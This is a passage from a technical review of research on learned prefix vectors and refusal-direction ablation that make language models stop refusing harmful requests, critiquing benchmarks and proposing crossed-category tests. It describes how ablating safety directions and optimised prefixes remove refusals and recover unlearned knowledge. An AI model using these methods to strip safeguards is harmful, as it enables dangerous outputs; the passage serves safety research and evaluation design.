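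Ablation is closer to what a jailbreak does, since it removes refusals. Ablating one general safety direction in Gemma eliminated refusals of hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, tested on 47 previously refused prompts from each set. For requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or addressed to the model as if it were human, 34–45% of refusals remained. The figures were 11–49% in Llama 3 8B and 15–47% in Qwen 7B, but Joad and colleagues chose prompts that Gemma had refused, so there is no proper baseline for the other two models. A prefix that suppressed this general direction should therefore transfer across harmful subjects, but could still fail on requests that the model declines for other reasons.

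Joad and colleagues also ablated each category's own direction in Gemma. No ablation stopped more than about 14% of refusals in a pool of 227 prompts drawn from all 11 sets, and ablating the hate speech direction stopped fewer than 1%. Ablation is very sensitive to how the direction is estimated, so these low rates don't show that the categories are irrelevant. Ablating a direction estimated from one sample of a general safety dataset stopped 2% of refusals, while ablating one estimated from a curated sample of the same dataset stopped 76%.

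Geometry may explain part of this. Suppose refusal depends on a representation's component along a direction u, and a researcher ablates another direction r, which has cosine similarity c with u. If the representation points along u, ablation leaves 1 − c² of that component. When c is 0.7, 51% remains, which may be enough for the model to keep refusing. A direction similar to u can therefore work for steering even if ablating it doesn't stop the model from refusing.

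Directions stopped more refusals when they were built from equal numbers of prompts from all 11 sets, with averages of 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues give higher figures of 81%, 70% and 87% in their summary, but in their detailed results those come from other selections of prompts. Either way, the different kinds of refusal seem to share a substantial component.

### Shared and category-specific latents

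A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions called latents, gives a finer breakdown. For each set of prompts, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that Gemma refused than on benign prompts that it answered. They then compared the top 1,000 from each set. In a middle layer, the hate speech and crime lists shared 951 latents. Only 3 latents on the hate speech list and 7 on the crime list appeared on no other list.

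Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core of refusal latents with a tail of specialised ones. GPT-4 labelled some of the specialised latents as concerning harassment or requests for criminal methods, but the labels depend on which examples it was shown. One latent seemed to concern missing inputs when GPT-4 saw examples from all the data, but seemed to concern malware and the exposure of personal information when it saw only crime prompts.

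The overlap counts probably overstate how much the categories share. Khindkar and Povarova report that an autoencoder of this type for Gemma has about 91 latents active at a time, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Joad and colleagues also count 893 latents common to all 11 lists in the middle layer but only 767 common to some pairs of lists, so at least one of these counts must be wrong. A common core plausibly exists, but its size is uncertain.

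Khindkar and Povarova found a clearer division in the same model. They compared refusals of harmful content with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as a request for its system prompt. For each type they fitted a linear classifier to separate 10 prompts from 10 neutral questions, and the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.252. So few prompts are always linearly separable in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so the fit alone proves little. The better evidence comes from removing the 250 latents most closely associated with each type:

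| Latents removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of self-reference questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content latents | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference latents | 95% | 35% |

Removing randomly chosen latents changed nothing. This is the pattern we would expect if the two types of refusal used partly separate mechanisms. However, each type had only 10–20 test prompts, and a rate of 55% on 20 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of about 34–74%.

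When self-reference refusals fell, the model mostly deflected instead, without disclosing much more. A language-model judge found that outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% of responses while deflections rose from 35% to 50%. Likewise, when Khindkar and Povarova steered self-reference prompts along a direction for harmful content, Gemma still refused over 80% of them, but its use of safety vocabulary rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens. Random directions of matched size gave 1.1–2.2. The word list included stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", which accounts for some of the rise.

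All these results come from one model family, though Khindkar and Povarova repeated the steering experiment on a smaller Gemma. More importantly, they grouped prompts about drugs, weapons, computer crime and stalking into a single harmful type, so the experiment doesn't show whether one could remove refusals about drugs and keep those about weapons. In a later layer, removing the harmful-content latents also made answers to self-reference questions more compliant, which suggests that even the separation between their two types may weaken closer to the output.

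### Harmfulness apart from refusal

These studies measured representations at the end of the template, just before the reply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this may be a poor place to look for what the model represents about the request. The paper compares that position with the last token of the instruction. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, but only the later one can also attend to the template tokens that follow it. Without those tokens, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B, and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form after the instruction ends.

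To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues examined cases where the two diverge, namely harmful instructions that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They calculated the average representation of refused harmful instructions, μ_H, and of answered harmless ones, μ_S, and gave each unusual case a score:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_S)

A positive score means h is more similar to the refused harmful instructions. At the last instruction token, scores were mostly positive for harmful instructions that the model answered and mostly negative for harmless ones that it refused, so the representations grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, so the representations grouped by refusal.

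Zhao and colleagues then took a difference-of-means direction at each position, calling the one from the instruction token the harmfulness direction and the one from the template token the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Steering harmless instructions along either direction could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. We therefore can't tell from a count of refusals which of the two an intervention has changed.

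Their inversion question avoids this problem. After an instruction, such as one to kill the lights in a room, it asks whether following the instruction could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Normally "No" suggests refusal and "Certainly" suggests compliance, but here a model that judges the instruction harmful should reply "Certainly".

For harmless instructions, steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its replies from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful instructions, steering against the harmfulness direction produced "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not. Results for Llama 3 were similar. This is good evidence that the refusal direction can change a model's response without changing its assessment of the request.

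The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the entire input because adding it to the instruction alone had little effect. The interventions therefore differed in location as well as direction. The researchers also adapted the wording of the question to each model, and compared the two directions with each other rather than with random directions.

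### Category structure at the end of the request

Zhao and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence for category-level structure. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a dataset of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to the harmfulness directions for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions.

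The second figure is close to the 0.81–0.92 that Joad and colleagues found between harmful subjects in Gemma, also at a template token. Together, the two studies suggest that representations of harmful subjects are fairly distinct at the end of the request and much more similar at the later position, where refusal forms. A researcher who measured only the later position could easily miss a category shift.

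Zhao and colleagues tested whether the difference has any effect. They steered Qwen2 against different harmfulness directions and asked it the inversion question about instructions involving hate, harassment and violence. Qwen2 classified all the instructions as harmless when steered against the matching category's direction, 52% when steered against the average of all the categories' directions, and 32% when steered against the direction for political campaigning. A category-specific shift can apparently change how a model classifies requests in that category more effectively than a general harmfulness shift.

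But the direction for adult content also reached 100%, so the effect was not unique to the matching category. The reported test covers one target category in one model, and each figure comes from the layer where the intervention worked best. If the result holds up, a category shift should transfer to some other categories, particularly those that the model represents similarly. Testing whether a category-specific prefix fails on a distant category is therefore fairer than requiring it to fail on every other category.

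### What refusal depends on in four models

A model might represent harm categories separately but not use the differences between them when it refuses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates the related question of whether refusal in four open-weight models depends on a broad representation of moral content or only on a narrow signal of harm.

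The main experiment used OLMo-3 7B and pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of one request's representation with the corresponding part from its partner, and measured how far the model's refusal signal and its moral-judgment signal moved. The replacement was limited to k dimensions of a subspace that captures moral content. For each signal, the transfer is

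R(k) = change from the limited replacement / change from the full replacement

| Dimensions replaced (k) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Transfer to refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Adding dimensions beyond the third increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal. A single harm direction transferred to refusal at 0.33, at least as much as the larger moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and little on other moral content. That seems reasonable, though with only 42 pairs, the 95% interval for a summary measure of the gap between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

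The other models do not all follow this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer to refusal was 0.85, about the same as the 0.79 for judgment, and the harm direction alone gave 0.59, so refusal in that model appears to draw on much broader content. The result for Qwen2.5 7B was inconclusive, with 19 pairs, and the evidence for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, is only correlational. The study bears on the category-shift explanation indirectly, because moral content is not the same as a category of harm. Still, if models differ this much in what refusal depends on, a prefix that works through a category in one model may have to work differently in another.

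The study also suggests that unrelated directions can have high cosine similarities by chance at the template token where refusal forms. Representations there varied along the equivalent of only 9–15 dimensions in these models, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the request in the three models with a reported value. In d dimensions, two random unit vectors have a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for 3,584 dimensions but 0.26 for 15. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that 5% of unrelated directions at the template token would have a similarity above 0.41–0.51, depending on the model.

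If Gemma has a similar bottleneck, the 0.252 between Khindkar and Povarova's directions is no higher than chance, and the same may be true of many of the values between 0.4 and 0.6 that Joad and colleagues report. The directions for different refusal reasons could then be essentially unrelated. The values of 0.81–0.92 between harmful subjects would still be well above chance.

Reblitz-Richardson also repeated a version of the inversion test. Steering along a harm direction initially flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test on the Llama model, with matched steering strength and a random-direction control, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe", the opposite of the expected effect. Zhao and colleagues used an earlier Llama model and a different procedure, so this doesn't directly refute their finding, but it does mean the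 causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is stronger in Qwen models than in Llama models.

### Three targets, one behaviour

A prefix could therefore stop refusals by changing how the model represents a particular harm category, harmfulness in general or refusal. Other kinds of jailbreak have been found to affect the last two. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes made a model represent a harmful request as harmless, whereas optimised suffixes and prompt templates mainly weakened the refusal signal.

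Within-category transfer can't tell these targets apart, but other measurements can:

| What the prefix changes | Unseen requests, same category | Distant harmful categories | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of one category | High success | Baseline | Lower within the category | Lower within the category |
| Harmfulness in general | High success | High success | Lower for all harmful requests | Lower for all harmful requests |
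| Refusal | High success | High success | Little change | Lower for all requests the model would refuse |

To test whether the prefix acts on harmfulness or refusal, which success rates alone can't show, a researcher could put it before a harmful request followed by the inversion question. If the model now classifies the request as harmless, the prefix has probably changed the category or harmfulness representation. If the model still classifies the request as harmful but answers it when asked directly, the prefix more likely acts on refusal.

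This test needs a control, because a prefix that forces an agreeable opening might produce "Certainly" whatever the question. The reply would then look like correct detection of harm, even if the prefix had only made that word more likely. Swapping the required replies, so that "Certainly" means harmless, would show whether this had happened.

Over-refused questions, such as the one about killing a Python process, are less useful for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless instructions Llama 2 refused already had low harmfulness scores, so a prefix would have little harmfulness to remove. The model may also refuse these questions in a different way from harmful ones. Joad and colleagues compared the direction separating refused from answered benign prompts with the usual direction, which separates refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones, and found an average similarity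 of only about 0.10. A prefix trained on over-refused questions can show whether its effect stays within a subject, but its mechanism may not carry over to requests that the model represents as harmful.

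## Transfer to unseen requests

The obvious first test of whether a prefix has only memorised its training prompts is to try it on unseen requests. This test is simple because it requires only the model's replies, not its representations, but the unseen requests are hard to choose. If they closely resemble the training prompts, a prefix that works as a lookup can pass. If they all belong to the training category, so can a prefix that suppresses refusals in general.

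### What to hold out

The mildest test of a prefix trained on twelve over-refused questions about stopping and starting computer programs is to paraphrase those questions. Changing "How can I kill a Python process?" to "How do I kill a process in Python?" tests very little, because a memorised fix might still work after such a small change. "My script has hung, how do I put it out of its misery?" is a harder test because it shares almost no words with the original. A prefix might respond to particular words instead of the subject, as a gate in the first layer must, and only a thorough rewording would reveal this.

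Rewording a request may also lead the model to answer it without any prefix. *Intent Laundering* (2026) tested ten models on AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, and concluded that the models refused mainly because of "triggering cues", expressions with overtly negative or sensitive connotations, and much less because of the underlying risk. A paraphrase that leaves out the word "kill" might therefore get an answer even without the prefix. Researchers have to run every test request without the prefix first and drop those the model answers.

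The next test after paraphrases uses new requests from the same category, ideally by a different writer, since one person's questions tend to share phrasing. The test after that uses whole categories that were not in the prefix's training data. Some should be close to the training category and some distant, because a real category shift may also affect neighbouring categories, as the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest.

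The last group is harmless requests that the model answers even without a prefix. *JailbreakBench* (2024) is a useful template because it pairs each of its 100 distinct harmful requests, spread across ten broad categories, with a benign request on exactly the same topic. If a prefix makes the model misread a topic, its answers to benign requests on that topic should get worse, while its answers to other benign requests should not. If the prefix instead forces the model to start with a particular opening, that opening would appear in answers to both kinds of benign request. However, 18% of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, so a prefix trained on AdvBench may already have been trained on some of them.

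Each of these tests also needs a random control. *Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Those vectors acted inside the model, not at its input, so the figures don't carry over directly to prefixes. But if random vectors matched to the learned prefix in number and length got answers to 20% of requests from a distant category, a learned prefix that also scored 20% there would have shown no transfer.

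### Near-duplicates in the benchmarks

Studies of learned vectors usually train on part of one benchmark and test on the rest. This is a fair test only if the requests are really different from one another, and many in AdvBench are not. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several dozen of its roughly 500 entries amount to the same request for help building bombs. *The AI Safety Illusion*, a LessWrong post, measured the similarity between entries and found that over 70% scored above 0.9 and more than 11% were near-duplicates, scoring above 0.99. In a collection of school mathematics problems cut to the same size as AdvBench, the entries were much less alike. *Position* (2025), a critique of safety evaluations, lists small, repetitive and inconsistently subsampled datasets among the field's general problems.

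A short calculation shows how far duplicates can distort a random split. Suppose a request belongs to a group of m near-copies, and half the benchmark goes into training. The probability that at least one of the other copies lands in the training half is about

1 − (1/2)^(m − 1)

which is 94% for a group of five. If 70% of the benchmark consisted of such groups, a pure lookup that also worked on near-copies would succeed on 0.70 × 0.94, or about 66%, of the supposedly unseen requests. With only a quarter of the data in training, the figure would still be about 48%. The group size is my assumption for the sake of the example, and a stored fix would not necessarily carry over between two requests with a similarity of 0.9. Still, a held-out success rate of 60% on such a benchmark would be weak evidence against memorisation.

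Grouping near-copies before splitting the data, and putting each group entirely in the training set or the test set, keeps test requests from being near-copies of training prompts. Plotting success against each test request's similarity to its nearest training prompt also helps. Success should fall steeply as similarity declines if the attack works as a lookup, but stay roughly flat up to the edge of the category if it shifts the whole category.

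### Crossing two categories

To test whether a prefix is specific to a category, a researcher can train one prefix on category A and another on category B, then apply both to unseen requests from both categories. Write s_AB for the success rate of A's prefix on B's requests. The interaction is

s_AA − s_AB − s_BA + s_BB

It measures how much better the prefixes do on their own categories than on each other's. Two invented cases show the range:

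| | s_AA | s_AB | s_BA | s_BB | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General suppression | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Category-specific effect | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.43 |

The within-category success rates are identical in the two rows, so a study that reported only those could not tell the cases apart.

The interaction also removes some irrelevant differences. One prefix may be stronger than the other, and the model may refuse one category more firmly. If each success rate were simply the sum of a term for the prefix and a term for the requests, s_AB = p_A + q_B, the interaction would be

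(p_A + q_A) − (p_A + q_B) − (p_B + q_A) + (p_B + q_B) = 0

Real success rates don't add up like this, because they cannot exceed 1. Suppose A's prefix is strong and B's is weak, both suppress refusal in general, and the model refuses A's requests much more firmly than B's. The rates might be s_AA = 0.90, s_AB = 0.9986, s_BA = 0.10 and s_BB = 0.90. The interaction is then 0.70, although neither prefix is specific to anything. The problem is visible in the separate rates, since A's prefix works almost perfectly on B's requests. A category-specific effect requires both s_AB and s_BA to be low.

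Another safeguard is to repeat the calculation using the log-odds of each rate, ln(s / (1 − s)). The interaction is then 0 for the misleading example, about 1.1 for the general case in the table and 7.3 for the category-specific one.

All of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. If a prefix succeeds on 18 of 20 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 20 requests per rate, the interaction in either row of the table has a margin of error of about ±0.30, which is small enough to distinguish 1.43 from 0.13 but not 0.13 from zero. With 100 requests per rate, the margin falls to about ±0.14. JailbreakBench has about ten harmful requests per category, and 9 successes out of 10 are compatible with any true rate between 60% and 98%.

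More requests can't make up for too few categories, though. The claim is about concepts in general, so the category is the unit, and two categories provide a single comparison however many requests they contain. Requests from one category tend to succeed or fail together. If m is the number of requests per category and ρ the correlation between their outcomes, n requests carry about as much information as

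n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten categories of 20 requests each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 200 / 10.5, or about 19. A convincing study would need prefixes for perhaps ten categories, each tested on all the others, and several independently trained prefixes for each category.

### Vectors placed after the request

No published study of learned vectors seems to have run this design in full. Schwinn and colleagues came closest in scale, in a 2024 preprint on models that are now old. They used either half or a quarter of AdvBench's 520 requests for training and the rest for testing.

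The success rates close to 100% on unseen requests depend on a generous way of counting. Schwinn and colleagues saved the vectors at regular points during optimisation, and counted a request as answered if any of the saved versions worked on it. The result therefore describes a collection of attacks, and *Position* includes the mixing of single-trial and many-trial results in its list of evaluation problems. The preprint also gives success rates for the final vectors alone, which say more about how well one set generalises. For Llama 2 they were:

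| Number of vectors | Trained and tested on all requests | Trained on half, tested on the other half | Trained on a quarter, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 90.8% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 88.5% | 67.3% | 89.0% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 66.9% |

Using more vectors worked better on the training requests, but a single vector worked best on unseen ones. With 20 vectors, success was 16 to 29 percentage points lower on unseen requests than on training requests, while the single vector showed no such drop. We would expect this if the extra capacity went partly into memorising the training prompts. Schwinn and colleagues also found that the final vectors did worse than versions from earlier in the optimisation, which also suggests memorisation.

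The pattern has exceptions, however. Five vectors did better with a quarter of the data than with half. In Vicuna, another chat model, 20 vectors scored 71.2% on training requests and about 84–85% on unseen ones, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. But Vicuna is a poor test, because its replies were not significantly more toxic with the vectors than without them, so it may have complied readily without them.

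Near-duplicates could account for much of the 67% in the table, but they would have to be extremely common to account for the 91%. The NeurIPS version of the paper by Schwinn and colleagues strengthens the case against a pure lookup. They trained on the first half of the HarmBench requests and had a separate model judge the replies. Success on the second half was 91.6% for Llama 2, and 97.5% and 96.25% for two models trained to resist attacks. A lookup alone is now hard to believe, although these figures again seem to count repeated tries and HarmBench has duplicates too.

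In the preprint, the vectors almost always failed on twelve AdvBench requests in a Mistral model. Eleven of these requests concern illegal drugs, and the twelfth, about taxes, includes the word "legally", so all twelve contain the letters "legal". The preprint scored success by searching replies for refusal phrases, a method that Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge can mistake a compliant reply for a refusal. If one of the search terms matched "legal" or "illegal", a reply that merely repeated the request would have counted as a refusal. The cluster of drug requests may therefore come from the scoring rather than from how the model responds to that subject.

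A search for refusal phrases can also overcount successes. In one of the preprint's examples, the model responds to a request about murder with a guide to fraud, which the search would count as a success. Such a reply fits a forced opening or an unspecific disturbance better than it fits a category shift.

The most intuitive form of a category shift is a change in how the model reads a word such as "kill", but these vectors cannot have caused one because they came after the request. Vectors can therefore transfer very widely without altering the representation of the request, so high transfer by vectors placed before the request would not be evidence that they had altered it.

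### Forgotten facts about Harry Potter

Schwinn and colleagues ran a harmless version of the same test on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the fine-tuned model 3.6%. With learned vectors, the fine-tuned model recovered many of the answers.

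Universal vectors, each optimised for all 55 questions, had a higher success rate than vectors optimised for a single question. The best universal vectors reached 30.9%, compared with 25.5% for the best individual ones. Adding vectors lowered both rates, to 25.5% and 20% with 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A vector fitted to one question can meet its training criterion without making the model recall the answer, which is harder for a vector fitted to many questions at once. The difference between 30.9% and 25.5% is only three questions, but universal vectors did better in all six settings that the paper compares.

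The best result on unseen questions was 28.6% (12 of 42), from a single vector trained on a quarter of the set. This is close to the 30.9% on training questions, but its 95% interval is wide, at about 17–44%. Training on half the questions gave only 17.9% (5 of 28), and using five or 20 vectors trained on a quarter of the questions gave 16.7%.

The baseline is a more serious problem. These figures count a question as answered if the right answer appeared in any of 100 attempts. The 28.6% also includes text decoded from the model's intermediate layers, and without that text the figure was 23.8%. Schwinn and colleagues found that sampling 100 replies from the model without learned vectors produced the right answer for 27.8% of the questions, so the headline figure on unseen questions is hardly better than repeated sampling. The vectors did make each attempt more productive, since attempts that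 obtained an agreeing reply were right 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for plain sampling. This is better evidence that the vectors did something useful, though it does not come from the held-out questions.

Results were stronger on a second forgetting task, TOFU, a set of questions about invented content that researchers first teach to a model and then make it unlearn. Overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.26–0.28 without vectors. Adding vectors raised it to as much as 0.52 on unseen questions, almost as high as the best result on training questions.

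Schwinn and colleagues claim only that their vectors transfer "within one specific topic". That is fair, since each question set covers one topic and so can't show whether the vectors transfer outside it. A good experiment would be to take a model that had unlearned both subjects, train separate vectors on Harry Potter and on TOFU, and test each kind on both sets of questions. This would give all four success rates needed to measure the interaction, without using any harmful requests.

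### Learned prefixes in eight models

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, put their learned vectors before the request, so these are prefixes in the strict sense. They optimised a universal prefix on AdvBench for each of eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested it on held-out AdvBench requests. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how far each reply helped with the harmful request. They then subtracted the rating that the same model's replies received without the prefix, a baseline missing from many other studies.

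Gupta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times per model with different random seeds. Some prefixes transferred well to the held-out requests and others barely worked, even within one model. The researchers call the optimisation "curiously sensitive to randomness" and list its instability as a limit on their conclusions. The instability also complicates the crossed design, because if A's prefix fails on B, the cause may be an unlucky run rather than the category. Two prefixes trained on the same prompts might even work by different mechanisms, so each of the four success rates should be an average over several runs, and the variation between runs should be reported too.

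Their held-out requests have the same weakness as any split of AdvBench, and they did not separate categories. They noticed that some successful prefixes produced harmful and helpful replies without the stock opening of the dataset's reference answers. This counts against the simplest forced-opening account, in which one agreeable phrase is enough to make the model comply.

The main question in the paper is whether a prefix optimised on one model works on another. Gupta and colleagues grouped models whose vectors have the same number of entries, so that they could move prefixes between them unchanged. Almost none of the prefixes had any effect on the second model. A prefix could steer a concept in the first model and still fail on the second, because the two models' embedding spaces may be rotated relative to each other. The failures therefore don't show that the prefixes had merely stored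 quirks of the first model.

A model could turn an input x into a representation φ(x) with H dimensions and output w · φ(x), where w is a fixed vector. Rotating this model with a matrix Q gives a second model with representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output vector Qᵀw. The rotations cancel, so the two models give the same output for every x. However, adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ.

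A two-dimensional example shows that the effect of adding a vector can depend on a model's coordinates. The first model has the output vector w = (1, 0) and represents x as φ(x) = (2, 5), so its output is 2. The second model rotates both by a quarter-turn, giving the output vector (0, −1) and the representation (5, −2), so its output is also 2. Adding δ = (3, 0) to the representation raises the first model's output to 5. In the second model, the representation becomes (8, −2), but the output is still 2.

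For the most effective δ of a given length, the ratio of the second change to the first equals the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, this transfer ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its expected size is approximately

√(2 / (πH))

At 4,096 dimensions, the width of the 7–8-billion-parameter models in the study, that is about 0.012, so a vector would typically keep about 1% of its effect. Half the time, it would push the output the wrong way. The chance of it keeping at least 10% of its effect is below one in a hundred million.

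Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but a further experiment supports the idea. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved checkpoints, producing 13 closely related models. Prefixes consistently transferred well between these models, and many were as effective on the new model as on the original. The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for pairs of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for pairs of independently developed ones.

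Failure to transfer between independent models is not evidence for or against memorisation. A prefix that perfectly steered a category would fail in another model for the same reason that a lookup would, because both consist of numbers that have meaning only in the original model's coordinates. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) reports a similar result in a harmless setting, where most vectors learned for visual concepts worked in their own model but became effectively random in others. Successful transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base doesn't distinguish steering from memorisation either, since a stored fix should survive small changes to the weights about as well as a category shift would. To learn whether category-specificity is common across models, researchers should retrain the prefixes on each model and compare the interactions, rather than transfer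 the vectors between models.

### What MSE-Break reports

Of these studies, only *MSE-Break* makes the category claim outright. Saraswatula and colleagues report success rates above 90% across four open models, but their poster gives the result as "up to 92%", which describes the best case, so the average may be lower.

Both figures are values of s_AA in the crossed design, and both rows of the earlier table begin with a success rate of about 90%. Neither the abstract nor the poster gives a success rate for a prefix on another concept's requests, or for a random prefix of the same size. They also omit the number of requests used to calculate each rate and how similar those requests were to the training prompts. No full paper appears to have followed the workshop presentation. "Prompt-general" is thus plausible but hard to check, and "concept-specific" in its strong sense remains untested.

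The demonstration in which a model came to read "bomb" as "bunny" deserves more weight than the success rates. It suggests that learned vectors can change what a model takes a word to mean, and Saraswatula and colleagues report that a single token can do this. A prefix could therefore cause a category shift. But the demonstration covers only the word that the prefix was trained to change. If the prefix shifted the concept, it would also affect related words such as "grenade", and if the shift were specific, it would not affect "rocket" in a question about space travel. The prefixes that stopped refusals may also have worked differently, since a model that misreads a request would usually answer about the wrong thing. An answer about rabbits would be harmless and should not count as a successful jailbreak.

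Their finding that refused and accepted contexts are linearly separable is just as ambiguous. A boundary between refused and accepted mentions of narcotics could reflect something particular to narcotics, or it could reflect harmfulness or refusal on any subject. One could test this by fitting the boundary on narcotics and checking whether it also separates refused from accepted mentions of bombs.

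The nearest published evidence on that point favours the general reading. In *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) grouped harmful requests by similarity and trained attacks on each group, yet found that optimisation moved different prompts in much the same direction, away from refusal. Anyone who already has prefixes for two concepts could test the specific reading directly, without further training, by swapping them.

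## Reading the prefix vectors themselves

A prefix vector has as many entries as a token's embedding, so one can check which real words lie closest to it. This is much easier than swapping prefixes between categories, which takes many requests and training runs, but most of the evidence suggests that the closest words don't reliably show what concept a prefix steers. For example, a prefix trained on questions about computer programs might lie near "Linux" and "terminal" without steering the concept of system administration. Nearly all of this evidence comes from prefixes trained for harmless tasks.

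### The nearest word

The usual method compares a prefix vector p with the embedding e_w of every token w in the vocabulary:

reading of p = the token w with the largest p · e_w

Some researchers use cosine similarity or distance instead of the dot product. Each of these measures captures only a tiny fraction of the information the vector can store.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* how misleading the readings can be. They trained prefixes on GPT-2 for five text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, while also pulling the vectors towards the embeddings of an irrelevant text. The irrelevant texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. In four of the five tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than about 2% relative to a prefix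 trained without the pull. In the fifth, classifying questions, the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. One prefix for a five-way sentiment task read as a line of program code that keeps a number within a range, yet it scored 50.5%, about the same as the unconstrained prefixes.

When Khashabi and colleagues pulled the vectors towards correct descriptions of each task, the average loss was 1.6%, no better than the 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. Still, in the few examples the paper prints, some of the words that didn't match the chosen text suit the task. A sentiment prefix read "terrible sheep" where the text had "passive sheep", and a prefix for sorting news articles included the word "Category". But another sentiment prefix included "GoPro", and a reader who didn't already know the task would have trouble telling which words were clues.

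The experiment shows that a working prefix can have almost any reading, but not that ordinary training produces arbitrary readings. It also required a long enough prefix, since the overlap stayed below 60% with only four vectors. However, Khashabi and colleagues' explanation is fairly general. Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors in a region of embedding space. Because a vector passes through all the model's layers, small differences within that region can have large effects on the output. As this explanation would predict, the loss of accuracy on one sentiment task shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

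*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) found that learned prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Khashabi and colleagues deliberately kept their vectors near words. But it adds a second difficulty, because even the nearest word is a poor match for a vector that is far from every word.

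### Vectors that move while their reading stays the same

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* gives a more recent example, using prefixes of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning. Each vector started at the embedding of a randomly sampled token. In six models, 84–100% of the finished vectors were still closer to that token than to any other. Yet in five of the six, the median cosine similarity between a vector and its starting token was only 0.25–0.34.

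In a high-dimensional space, a vector can easily move far from its starting token without acquiring a new nearest word. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to its starting token has a component of about 0.95 perpendicular to it, so most of the vector is new. Another token becomes the nearest only if its similarity to the vector exceeds 0.30. If the other tokens' embeddings pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the highest similarity among 128,256 tokens would be only about 0.07. Real embeddings are not random, so some words would come closer than that, though evidently not often close enough. Reading each vector as its nearest word therefore mostly recovers the random tokens from which training began.

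The sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS 20B, had the opposite problem. Its vectors hardly changed direction during training. Their cosine similarity to their starting tokens was 0.999, which leaves a perpendicular component of about 4.5% of the vector's length. The nearest words would have been largely the same before and after training, even though the trained prefix moved the model 86.8% of the way towards the version it was meant to imitate, compared with 2% for the starting tokens alone.

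*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, the 2026 comparison of defences, reports a similar pattern for attacks, where successful perturbed embeddings stay close to their starting points. So a jailbreak prefix that started from the word "bread" might well still read as "bread" when it worked. A simple check is to retrain the prefix from different starting words. If the reading changes with the starting words while the behaviour stays the same, the reading contains little information about the behaviour.

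### Forty visual concepts

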